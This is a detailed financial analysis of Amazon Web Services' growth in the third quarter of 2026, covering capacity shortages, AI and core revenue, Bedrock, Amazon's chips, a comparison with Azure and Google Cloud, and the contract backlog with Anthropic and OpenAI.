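Growth of 8.9% a quarter compounds to about 41% a year (1.089 to the fourth power is 1.406), slightly more than the reported 39.3%. The quarterly figure is slightly inflated because AWS charges for much of its computing by the hour or second, and the third quarter has 92 days, compared with 91 in the second and 90 in the first. Sales per day grew about 11% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 8% in each of the other three quarters since September 2025, so on this measure the second quarter was unusually strong and the third returned to the earlier pace. The third quarter's daily sales growth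 of 7.8% compounds to only 35% a year. This adjustment is slightly too large, because some customers pay fixed monthly fees.

### Capacity

In July Jassy told analysts that even $220 billion of capital spending would leave AWS short of the capacity to meet 2026 demand, and that he expected the same in 2027, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). When a supplier has sold out, signing another customer doesn't increase its sales that quarter. Sales rise when it brings more equipment into service, though higher prices or fuller use of existing machines can also raise them.

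Capacity here means power, data centers and chips, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, an account of the October 2025 call. AWS needs all three in the same place, and they take different amounts of time to obtain. Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before servers go into it, but buys the servers only a few months ahead. By 2024, therefore, it had already started paying for most of the buildings that AWS could fill in the third quarter of 2026.

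Amazon added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power in the year to September 2025 and planned to add at least another gigawatt in the fourth quarter of 2025. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025), Jassy says AWS had twice the power capacity it had in 2022 and was on track to double it again by 2027.

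These statements imply a minimum for AWS's power capacity. If it doubled after 2022, and at least 3.8 gigawatts of the increase came in a single year, the total in autumn 2025 was at least 7.6 gigawatts. Doubling that by the end of 2027 would require adding an average of at least 0.84 gigawatts a quarter. When an analyst asked in July how much AWS would add in the second half of 2026, Jassy gave no number but said the doubling was on schedule.

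Power that doubles in two years grows 41% a year. If AWS's sales per gigawatt stayed constant, its sales would grow at the same rate, close to the 39% it reported. In the past, sales grew more slowly than power. They rose roughly 65%, from an average of about $20 billion a quarter in 2022 to $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while power doubled. New capacity can take time to fill, and sales per watt depend on the type of server and the price of renting it.

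Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator, a chip specialized for the calculations in AI models, about every 14 seconds. D'Innocenzio quotes him as saying customers were "gobbling it up". That works out to about 6,200 chips a day, or 570,000 a quarter. If each one draws between one and two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, a quarter's installations need 0.6 to 1.1 gigawatts, which is consistent with the building program. The count is a poor measure of computing power, because accelerators differ greatly in speed, and it does not account for any that AWS retires.

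Customers have already reserved much of the capacity that Amazon has yet to build. On a podcast released on 23 October by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Jassy said that capacity was sold out for 2026, largely sold out for 2027, and sold out for "a good chunk" of 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026). Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026) reports that management could see the largest deals, for hundreds of megawatts or more, into 2029.

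AWS reserves some capacity for customers without long contracts, who rent it on demand through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), its basic server rental service, or Bedrock, its service for using AI models. However, InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that software practitioners discussing Jassy's remarks described trouble getting ordinary EC2 servers on demand. Their accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that the shortage extends beyond AI chips.

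Jassy has an interest in describing capacity as scarce, since scarcity encourages customers to commit early and reassures investors about the spending. Rental prices for older equipment are a more specific sign of scarcity. Computing equipment normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but according to 鲍, short-term rentals of the previous generation of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, cost more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year.

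Higher prices may explain part of AWS's growth. Existing contracts fix the price for their whole term, but Jassy said in July that new ones take AWS's costs into account, and memory chips, hard drives and solid-state drives have become more expensive. Amazon does not separate price from volume in AWS's sales, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 39% came from customers using more computing.

### AI and core services

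Management divides AWS into AI and "core", which covers everything else, including ordinary computing, storage and databases. Amazon's segment accounts do not show this division, but management put AWS's AI run rate at over $15 billion for the first quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026) and, on the July call, at over $25 billion for the second.

If the run rates were exactly $15 billion and $25 billion, AI sales rose from $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion in one quarter. AI would then have made up 15% of AWS's second-quarter sales but accounted for 54% of the $4.6 billion increase from the first quarter. Core sales would have grown from about $34 billion to $36 billion, or 6%. Both run rates are minimums, so this split is uncertain. If the second-quarter AI run rate were $28 billion, core growth would fall to 4% and AI's share of the increase would rise to 70%.

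Core services mattered more over the full year. Management said AI sales were growing at triple-digit percentages, meaning they had at least doubled, so the second quarter's $6.25 billion was up from no more than $3.1 billion a year earlier. AI therefore contributed between $3.1 billion and $6.25 billion of AWS's $11.3 billion annual increase, and core services contributed the remaining 45% to 72%. For the third quarter, Jassy said core computing and storage had each grown at their fastest rate in recent years, but he gave no percentages.

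AI demand consists of training, which builds a model by adjusting it on large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Inference accounts for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to Millward, and its share is rising, although training revenue remains large.

AI developers need inference to run their own chatbots and coding tools, so a high share for inference does not by itself mean that ordinary companies have adopted AI widely. In July Jassy compared demand to a barbell. At one end, AI labs and a few very successful applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, use enormous amounts of computing. At the other, companies use AI to save money on tasks such as customer service and fraud detection. The middle is the software companies use to run their main operations, and most of it does not yet use inference heavily. Jassy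 expects the middle to become the largest source of demand, but said he did not know whether it would grow as steeply as the labs' use has.

### Bedrock and the arrival of OpenAI's models

Bedrock lets customers use AI models from many companies through a single service, with the same security and access controls. A bank can use one model to write code and a cheaper one to sort emails without sending its data to each model's developer. Customers typically pay by the token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

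Spending on Bedrock rose 170% from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the second quarter, customers spent more on Bedrock than in all earlier quarters combined, according to Statementdog. These figures imply that second-quarter spending was more than 3.7 times that of the fourth quarter of 2025, because first-quarter spending was already 2.7 times that amount and the second quarter exceeded the two combined.

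For the third quarter, Amazon reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, and that spending by Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the United States by revenue, had grown nearly sevenfold. If spending by all customers had also grown sevenfold, the average price of a token would have fallen by about 59%. A drop of that size is plausible, since prices for a given level of ability have been falling and customers can choose cheaper models, but it can't be confirmed from these figures because they cover different groups of customers.

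Amazon does not disclose Bedrock's sales in dollars. Jassy called it the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, but that description fits a wide range of sales figures. If all of Bedrock's sales grew sevenfold over the year, it would have supplied about 3% of AWS's $13 billion annual increase at a third-quarter run rate of $2 billion, or about 13% at a run rate of $8 billion.

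OpenAI's models filled a large gap in Bedrock's selection. They arrived one day after Microsoft's exclusivity ended, according to a GeekWire report linked in Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026). Management announced the addition with the first-quarter results in April, and during the third quarter AWS added several newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. It also opened a public preview of an OpenAI-powered service for building AI agents, which are programs that use models to carry out multi-step tasks.

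The effect of OpenAI's models on AWS's growth is unclear. Management said in October that use of the models on Bedrock was growing rapidly, but gave no figures. AWS's sales jumped in the second quarter, the first in which the models were available for most of the period, but sales would also have jumped if a large block of capacity had opened then. In a shortage, some of the OpenAI use may have taken up machines that other customers would have rented.

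Jassy predicts that Bedrock could become as large as EC2. He argues that within two to three years, six to eight models will each handle at least 95% of tasks, and that most customers will use several of them. If he is right, customers will value a service that makes it easy to switch between them. But customers can also buy directly from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent computing from AWS, so AWS could earn revenue from a model's use even when customers don't go through Bedrock.

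### Trainium and Graviton

Amazon designs two main families of chips for its data centers. Trainium is an accelerator for AI models, and Graviton is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software. AWS customers rent servers containing these chips. Amazon does not yet sell the chips themselves, but Jassy said in October that it intends to start offering Trainium outside AWS in late 2027.

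The chips business had a run rate above $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat, and above $25 billion in the second. It was still growing at triple-digit percentages in the third. This revenue overlaps with the AI revenue above, because when a customer rents Trainium to run a model, the payment presumably counts toward both. Adding the two run rates would therefore overstate the total.

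Growth in chip revenue also does not translate fully into AWS growth. A customer who moves an application from an Intel-based server to Graviton adds to chip revenue but may pay AWS less. Amazon says Graviton offers 30% to 40% more computing per dollar than the alternatives, and that its chips saved customers over $2 billion in the third quarter. An advantage of that size on $6.25 billion of quarterly chip revenue would save customers $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion, so the savings figure may restate the price advantage in dollars rather than provide separate evidence for it.

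Trainium probably contributed to growth mainly by giving AWS more accelerators than it could have bought from Nvidia alone. Trainium2 was fully subscribed in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*, and its successor was almost fully subscribed by April 2026.

Graviton has more customers, including 98% of the 1,000 largest users of EC2. That percentage covers any company that uses the chip at all, even for one small application.

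Commitments to spend on Trainium and on Graviton each grew more than 20-fold in the year to September. These are promises of future revenue, so they explain little of the third quarter's 39% growth. A few large contracts can also produce an increase that large. Trainium commitments exceeded $225 billion in April. If they were still about that size in September, a 20-fold rise would imply roughly $11 billion a year earlier. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to several gigawatts of Trainium.

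### The flywheel

Jassy says AI and core services are growing together because of a "flywheel". Companies move their applications and data to AWS, then want to run AI models close to them. Running those models also requires ordinary computing, storage and networking. AWS spends part of the extra revenue on improving its services, which attracts more companies.

The technical part of this account is sound. If an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle claims, for example, the model runs on an accelerator, but ordinary servers search the database for the customer's policy, run the program that calculates the payment and store a record of the decision. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, also needs ordinary servers. If the task is to write software, their CPUs run each attempt to check whether it works.

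Demand for AWS's agent tools is consistent with this explanation. Customers of AgentCore, a Bedrock service for running agents, deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. Lambda, which runs short pieces of code on request and suits the small jobs that agents generate, passed a run rate of $1 billion, or about half a percent of AWS's sales. It is one of the few AWS services with a published dollar figure. Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said in July that customers who invest in AI also spend more on core services.

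That pattern would also appear if growing companies were spending more on all kinds of technology. Core services also grow as companies move their existing systems to the cloud. Jassy estimates that 85% of global IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises, and expects most of it to shift to the cloud over the next 10 to 20 years. AI may speed up that move by helping to convert old software, but companies were moving to AWS long before the current AI boom.

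The size of the effect is even harder to establish. Based on the run-rate figures above, core sales grew between 16% and 30% in the year to June 2026, compared with about 17% for AWS as a whole the year before. That range could mean anything from no acceleration to a large one, so the evidence that core growth has sped up is mainly Jassy's statement. A stronger test would compare core spending by customers before and after they adopted AI services with spending by similar customers who did not, but Amazon has published no such comparison.

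If the flywheel works as Jassy describes, core revenue also depends on AI more than its name suggests. An AI lab that rents CPUs for reinforcement learning adds to core sales, but if it trained fewer models, it would spend less on both CPUs and accelerators.

For now, the shortage works against the flywheel because AI and core servers share the same limited electricity and floor space. Capacity that AWS gives to an AI lab is unavailable to a company that wants to move its ordinary applications. Customers who cannot get servers may go elsewhere, although InfoQ reports that practitioners found similar limits at other providers.

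## AWS growth compared with Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud

AWS grew more slowly than both of its main rivals in the quarter ended 30 September 2026. Its sales rose 39%, while revenue rose 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. AWS is still the largest of the three, which can explain most of the gap with Azure but not the gap with Google Cloud. Google Cloud had less than half of AWS's sales a year earlier, and its sales have since grown by more than AWS's in dollar terms. However, some of Google's increase came from selling AI hardware, which AWS does not yet do. The comparisons and margins below are calculated from reported figures.

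### What each company counts

All three growth rates cover July through September. Microsoft calls this the first quarter of fiscal 2027 because its financial year begins in July.

AWS and Azure are similar businesses, and neither includes a large office software unit. Azure grew 48%, according to Microsoft's results release, *FY27 Q1*. Growth excluding exchange-rate effects was also 48%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Microsoft had forecast about 45% in July.

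Microsoft used to publish Azure's quarterly growth rate without its revenue, so outsiders had to estimate the dollar amount. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed the revenue with these results. Azure's revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion, which implies about $22.4 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft also narrowed its definition of Azure. *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed the cloud services of GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code), other developer services, a security assistant and healthcare products. Azure now includes only infrastructure that customers pay for according to use. Older estimates of Azure's revenue used the wider definition, so they are not a sound basis for calculating its current growth.

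Azure is a closer match for AWS than Microsoft Cloud, a much broader total that includes the Microsoft 365 office programs. Microsoft Cloud grew 30% to $63.9 billion, which was slower than AWS, but Azure grew faster than AWS.

Google Cloud's scope is between the two. It consists mainly of Google Cloud Platform (GCP), which competes directly with AWS and Azure, but also includes Workspace, the business version of Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the whole segment's revenue at $30.71 billion.

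That revenue also includes sales of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which are its counterpart to Amazon's Trainium. Customers could previously only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google now also sells complete TPU systems, with networking and software, for customers to install in their own data centers. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's CEO, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth.

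The table uses each company's current definition. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Revenue a year earlier | 33.0 | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Dollars added over the year | 13.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | 42.2 | 29.4 | 24.8 |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 9% | 13% | 24% |
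| Dollars added since the previous quarter | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The figure for Google Cloud's second quarter comes from Moyo (2026), in *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*.

### Does AWS grow more slowly because it is larger?

A common defense of AWS is that percentage growth rates favor smaller businesses. An extra $1 billion of quarterly revenue is 3% growth for a business with $33 billion and almost 7% for one with $15 billion. If size alone explained the gap in growth rates, AWS would have added at least as many dollars of revenue as its rivals.

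AWS's quarterly revenue grew by $13.0 billion over the year, more than Azure's $10.8 billion. If Azure had added as many dollars as AWS, it would have grown 58% instead of 48%.

The latest quarter is less favorable to AWS. AWS and Azure added almost the same dollar amount between the second and third quarters, although AWS started more than 40% larger. AWS's lead over Azure in dollars added therefore came from earlier in the year. One quarter is limited evidence, especially since AWS's second quarter was unusually strong, but another quarter like the third would make the defence look weak against Azure too.

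Size was evidently not the main limit on AWS's growth. AWS had $33.0 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2025, about what Azure has now, and was growing 20%. Azure was growing 48% when it reached that size a year later. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AWS because demand for AI computing was much stronger by then. But AWS's own growth rate nearly doubled over the same year, to 39%, while the business became much larger.

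Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion over the year, $2.6 billion more than AWS's, from a base less than half as large. AWS would have had to grow 47% to add as much. On the reported figures, AWS's larger size does not explain why it grew at a slower rate than Google Cloud.

AWS's lead is shrinking as a result. Its share of the three businesses' combined revenue fell from 47% in the third quarter of 2025 to 42% a year later. Azure's share slipped from 32% to 30%, while Google Cloud's rose from 21% to 28%. These figures differ from market shares, which would also count other suppliers, such as Oracle and Alibaba, and would exclude Google's Workspace office software and probably hardware sales. AWS's share of the whole market is below 42%, because the missing suppliers' revenue is larger than Workspace's.

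### How much Google's hardware sales matter

Selling a machine brings in revenue sooner than renting it out. If a customer buys a TPU system for $500 million, the seller normally records the full amount on delivery. If the customer paid the same total in rent over five years, the seller would record $25 million a quarter. A business that starts selling equipment can therefore report a sudden rise in growth, which will fade unless it sells even more the following year.

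Google has not disclosed the amount, so the next table shows the effect of several possible amounts, assuming that Google sold no TPU systems in the third quarter of 2025.

| Assumed TPU system sales, third quarter of 2026 | Google Cloud's growth without them | Dollars added without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103% | $15.6 billion |
| $1 billion | 96% | $14.6 billion |
| $3 billion | 83% | $12.6 billion |
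| $5 billion | 70% | $10.6 billion |

Google Cloud almost certainly grew faster than AWS on any definition. Hardware sales would have to exceed $9.6 billion, almost a third of the segment's revenue, to bring growth in the rest of Google Cloud down to AWS's rate. Sales that high would be hard to reconcile with Kurian's statement that growth without TPU systems was "very, very strong".

Google Cloud's lead over AWS in dollars added is much less secure. If system sales were more than about $2.6 billion, the rest of Google Cloud added less than AWS did. Those sales can be roughly estimated from the previous quarter's growth. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported 82% growth for April through June. If Google sold no systems in that quarter and the rest of the business kept growing 82%, system sales in the third quarter were about $3.1 billion. But growth may also have risen for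 other reasons, which would make system sales smaller.

Workspace's office software probably grows much more slowly than AI computing, so including it lowers Google Cloud's growth rate while adding to its dollar increase. Alphabet does not publish Workspace revenue, but if it rose from $4.0 billion to $4.6 billion, for example, the rest of the segment would have grown 134% and added about $15.0 billion.

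Without hardware and Workspace, Google may have added slightly more or slightly less revenue than AWS. Even a tie would weaken the argument that AWS's percentage growth is slower because AWS is larger, since Google would have added as much revenue from a far smaller base of customers and data centers. For that argument to hold, AWS would have to add clearly more revenue in dollars than Google, as it does compared with Azure over the full year.

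### Operating margins

Google Cloud has nearly matched AWS's operating margin. Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, or from 24% of revenue to 36%. AWS's margin rose from 35% to 39% over the same period, so the gap narrowed from about 11 percentage points to between two and three.

Google Cloud's operating income also rose more, by about $7.5 billion compared with $6.4 billion at AWS. Each business earned about 48 or 49 cents of operating income on every additional dollar of revenue. So far, Google does not appear to have accepted lower profits to grow faster.

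The margin comparison has the same scope problem as the revenue comparison. Workspace and TPU systems affect Google Cloud's margin, and Alphabet does not report the profit on either. Google records no depreciation on a system after selling it, but depreciation on a machine it rents out reduces profit for years. The margin in a quarter with large hardware sales may therefore be a poor guide to the profitability of the rental business.

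Microsoft does not publish an operating margin for Azure. The closest figure is for Agents and Infra, one of the two segments the company now reports. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives the segment's operating income as $40.6 billion. That is 53% of its $76.8 billion in revenue, far above AWS's margin.

The segment's overall margin does not show whether Azure is more or less profitable than AWS. The segment also includes Microsoft 365 and licences for software that runs on customers' own servers, and another copy of a finished program costs very little to supply. If the rest of the segment earned a 60% margin, Azure's would be 43%. If the rest earned 75%, Azure's would be only 24%.

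### Backlogs

A backlog shows how much future revenue customers have contracted for, but not when the supplier will deliver the services. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. This figure includes contracts for Microsoft 365 and other software as well as Azure, so it is not directly comparable with a cloud segment's backlog.

Microsoft's commercial bookings, the value of contracts signed during the quarter, fell 12% from a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese account of the results. They fell because the third quarter of 2025 had included an unusually large Azure order. The backlog could still grow 73% over the year because it includes all contracts Microsoft has yet to fulfill, including those signed in the intervening quarters.

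Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. It was 3.7 trillion in September 2026, according to the headline of 王 (2026), *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*. The headline names no currency, but the amount is almost certainly in yuan, which would be $520 billion to $550 billion at 6.7 to 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

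If that reading is right, the backlog more than tripled in a year while revenue doubled. The backlog rose from about two and a half years of revenue, at the sales rate of the time, to more than four. Google Cloud has therefore not grown by using up old orders. However, a few very large contracts could account for much of the increase, and the total does not show how many customers placed the orders.

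### What could explain the gap

Accounting differences explain some of Google Cloud's growth lead over AWS, but very little of Azure's. Microsoft now defines Azure narrowly, and it does not attribute Azure's 48% growth to chip sales or office software.

Capacity is probably part of the explanation. AWS has been selling nearly everything it can supply, and 格隆汇 quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying that customer demand still exceeded supply.

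Azure grew partly by getting more revenue from equipment it already had. Some computing capacity that Microsoft had arranged to get from other companies arrived late, which helped keep its capital spending to $45.2 billion, below the more than $50 billion it had forecast. Azure still beat its growth forecast by three percentage points, worth about $0.7 billion. Hood said engineers had freed up capacity by using processors and storage more efficiently, and that token prices for high-quality AI models had been higher than expected.

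Azure was also short of capacity but grew faster than AWS, so a shortage alone does not explain AWS's slower growth. Outsiders could separate the effect of construction speed from those of price and efficiency only if the companies published the capacity they added and the revenue they earned from it, using the same definitions. Capital spending is only a rough substitute. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion, but part of any quarter's spending pays for buildings that will not hold servers until later.

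Apart from the accounting, Google can increase its revenue even when its own data centers are full, because a TPU system in a customer's data center uses the customer's electricity and floor space. Google has also arranged for Oracle and Crux AI, a supplier of AI infrastructure, to offer TPU systems. Amazon's chips can add to AWS's sales only as fast as AWS finds power and space for them, at least until it starts offering Trainium outside its own data centers.

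The chief executive of 66degrees, which sells Google's cloud services, gave Haranas a broader explanation, that only Google combines its own chips, data centers, AI models and tools for building agents. His company benefits when customers choose Google, and the claim is too strong, since Amazon also designs chips and sells agent tools. Kurian describes Gemini, Google's family of AI models, as helping the rest of the business in much the same way as Jassy's flywheel, in which AI use increases demand for core services. Since both companies describe this effect, it cannot explain why Google Cloud grew more than twice as fast as AWS unless it is much stronger at Google.

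Large AI customers could explain more. One contract with an AI lab can add billions of dollars a year, so growth rates can depend considerably on which suppliers win a few such contracts. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" may produce a few good quarters but is not a business. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, took this as a swipe at rivals. Nadella said Microsoft would accept large deals at the right price and otherwise build a broader customer base.

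Nadella has an obvious interest in presenting Microsoft's customers as better than its rivals', and Microsoft has also relied on large buyers, including the one whose order distorted its bookings. But if Microsoft has been turning down some large deals over price, Azure outgrew AWS without them. Demand from a few AI labs would then explain Azure's lead less convincingly than Google's.

Google's figures suggest that demand is both broad and heavily concentrated. Kurian said Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including AI labs and financial institutions. Companies that were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 more than quadrupled their spending over the year. This measure is useful because it excludes spending by new customers.

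But heavy users dominate the volume. Over twelve months, more than 2,600 customers each used at least 100 billion tokens, and about 75 of them each used at least 10 trillion. Those 75 therefore used at least 750 trillion tokens in total, and the others used at least roughly 250 trillion combined. Both totals are minimums, so the true split could be different, and token use does not translate directly into revenue because prices vary by model. Google has not disclosed how much of the $15.6 billion increase came from its largest customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead over AWS would remain if it lost one or two of them.

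## The contract backlog and Amazon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, AWS had contracts for $578 billion of services it had not yet delivered, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for about 40% of this. Amazon has invested about $33 billion in them, so it is helping to finance two of its largest customers. Its holding in Anthropic is also why net income fell in a quarter when operating income rose 61%. The shares, ratios and estimates below are calculated from reported figures unless a source is cited.

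### What the backlog counts

AWS adds a contract's value to its backlog when the customer signs, then subtracts the value of the services as it delivers them. Suppose a bank agrees to spend $500 million on AWS over five years. The backlog rises by $500 million, but revenue does not change until the bank starts using the servers. If the bank uses $20 million of services in the first quarter, revenue rises by $20 million and the backlog falls by the same amount. Amazon (2026) counts only contracts with an original term of more than a year, so a start-up that rents servers by the hour adds to revenue but not to the backlog.

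Customers have paid for little of the backlog in advance. Amazon records payments it receives before providing a service as unearned revenue, which was $25.0 billion at the end of 2025. That sum includes Prime memberships, but even if all of it had come from AWS customers, it would have equaled about 7% of the $364 billion backlog in March 2026.

A backlog should not include plans or options. When Anthropic expanded its agreement with AWS in April 2026, it announced that it was securing "up to" five gigawatts of capacity, with an option to buy future generations of Amazon's chips. Neither term obliges Anthropic to buy anything. However, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a binding minimum of $110.0 billion in spending with Amazon from May 2026 through April 2036. If Anthropic uses less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon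 seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Amazon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI also commit Amazon to how well its chips perform, and AWS earns the revenue only as it brings the promised capacity into service. In July, management told analysts that its construction plans already accounted for the backlog, according to Statementdog.

As of 31 March 2026, the weighted-average remaining life of Amazon's long-term contracts was 5.5 years. It has probably risen since, because Anthropic's ten-year commitment dates from April. Adding $110 billion with a ten-year life to the March backlog would raise the average to about 6.5 years. If spread evenly over 5.5 to 6.5 years, the September backlog would supply $89 billion to $105 billion of revenue a year, about half of AWS's $184 billion run rate. Deliveries will probably start below that level and grow. Amazon says OpenAI's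 commitment to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, for example, begins to ramp up only in 2027.

The backlog equaled about 3.1 years of AWS sales at the third-quarter pace, up from 1.5 years in September 2025. Google Cloud's backlog appears to exceed four years by the same measure.

### How much comes from Anthropic and OpenAI

The backlog rose most in the periods when the two labs signed their largest contracts. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

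| Date | Backlog | Increase since previous date | Large contracts signed in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 200 | | |
| 31 March 2026 | 364 | 164 | OpenAI: 38, then a further 100 |
| 30 June 2026 | 496 | 132 | Anthropic: at least 110 |
| 30 September 2026 | 578 | 82 | OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and others: amounts undisclosed |

The starting figure of $200 billion was low partly because it left out several deals from October 2025. Amazon (2025) told analysts on that month's call that these deals together exceeded its total deal volume for the third quarter of 2025. The June figure comes from *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026).

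In early 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion commitment. Including Anthropic's minimum, the two labs' contracts total $248 billion, equal to 43% of the September backlog and about two-thirds of its increase over the year. Their actual share is slightly lower because both labs have already used some of the services they contracted for. If they had used $10 billion between them by September, it would be 41%.

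Amazon does not name the customers in its backlog, so this estimate could be too high or too low. Its filing mentions OpenAI's $100 billion expansion next to the backlog figure but does not confirm that the figure includes the full amount. If the backlog included none of the expansion, the labs' share would be about 26%. That seems unlikely, because other customers would have to account for at least $126 billion of the backlog's increase between September and March. The share could also be above 43%, because OpenAI signed another AWS agreement in the third quarter for an undisclosed amount.

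On the October 2026 call, management described the backlog as diversified, according to 鲍. The figures partly support this. Without the $248 billion, the backlog would be $330 billion, 65% more than the entire backlog a year earlier, so other customers' commitments have grown faster than AWS's sales. But a few other very large buyers, such as Meta, could account for much of the remainder, and AWS depends on two young companies for around 40% of its contracted revenue, which is concentrated by any ordinary standard.

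The two labs matter less to current sales than to the backlog. Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's minimum commitment is $11.0 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's run rate. Its actual spending may be well above that, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic publishes the figure.

### Why net income fell

Net income fell only because of the $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier. Without that gain, and at the same average tax rate, net income in the third quarter of 2025 would have been about $14.1 billion. On that basis, it rose 46% to $20.7 billion. If the FTC settlement and severance costs are also excluded, the increase is roughly 19%.

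Amazon's gains on Anthropic appear irregularly because it holds two kinds of Anthropic securities and accounts for them differently. From 2023 through 2025 it invested $8.0 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon estimates the notes' value every quarter but records the gain in a balance-sheet account called accumulated other comprehensive income, not in net income.

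Amazon has since converted some of the notes into nonvoting preferred stock. Each conversion moves the profit that has built up on the converted notes into net income. Amazon then adjusts the stock's recorded value only if Anthropic sells similar shares at a different price or the investment loses value, and it includes those adjustments in net income.

In the first quarter of 2026, converting notes produced a gain of $4.5 billion, and a higher price for Anthropic's shares added $12.3 billion to the value of Amazon's preferred stock. Together these gains raised pre-tax profit by $16.8 billion. At the end of March, Amazon valued its preferred stock at $32.0 billion and its remaining notes at $42.2 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that these values reflected a February funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

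A later round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which sharply raised Amazon's second-quarter net income. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion on operating income of $27.5 billion, with another $53.4 billion of non-operating income, primarily from Anthropic. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, cautioned investors to view the unusually large earnings beat in that context. At the quarter's average tax rate, net income without the $53.4 billion would have been about $21 billion, close to the third-quarter figure.

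The preferred stock alone could have produced most of that gain. Investors put $65 billion into the later round. If the $965 billion valuation includes that money, the existing shares were worth $900 billion, or about 2.4 times the February valuation. Applying that increase to the $32.0 billion of preferred stock, plus the $5 billion that Amazon bought in April, gives a gain of about $51 billion. This estimate does not account for any other new shares, but it suggests that Amazon had not yet recorded most of the profit on the notes in net income by June.

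### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its initial public offering (IPO) raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). The stock closed its first day 17% higher, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Companies that own listed shares normally revalue them at the market price at the end of each quarter and include the change in net income, so Amazon will no longer need to wait for a funding round to revalue its Anthropic stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, says that the company's strategic partners mainly hold nonvoting Class N shares. These have the same economic rights as the listed shares and generally convert into them when the partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so the market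 price should be a reasonable guide to their value.

Amazon's fourth-quarter report is therefore likely to contain another very large gain. By the same rough method as above, its preferred stock in Anthropic was worth about $93 billion at the price of the last private round, including another $5 billion that Amazon invested in that round. After subtracting the new money, the offer price valued Anthropic about 47% higher than that round did, which would add more than $40 billion to the value of the stock. If the remaining notes also become shares, the profit built up on them will pass into net income too. That profit was $36.3 billion in March, before Anthropic's valuation more than doubled.

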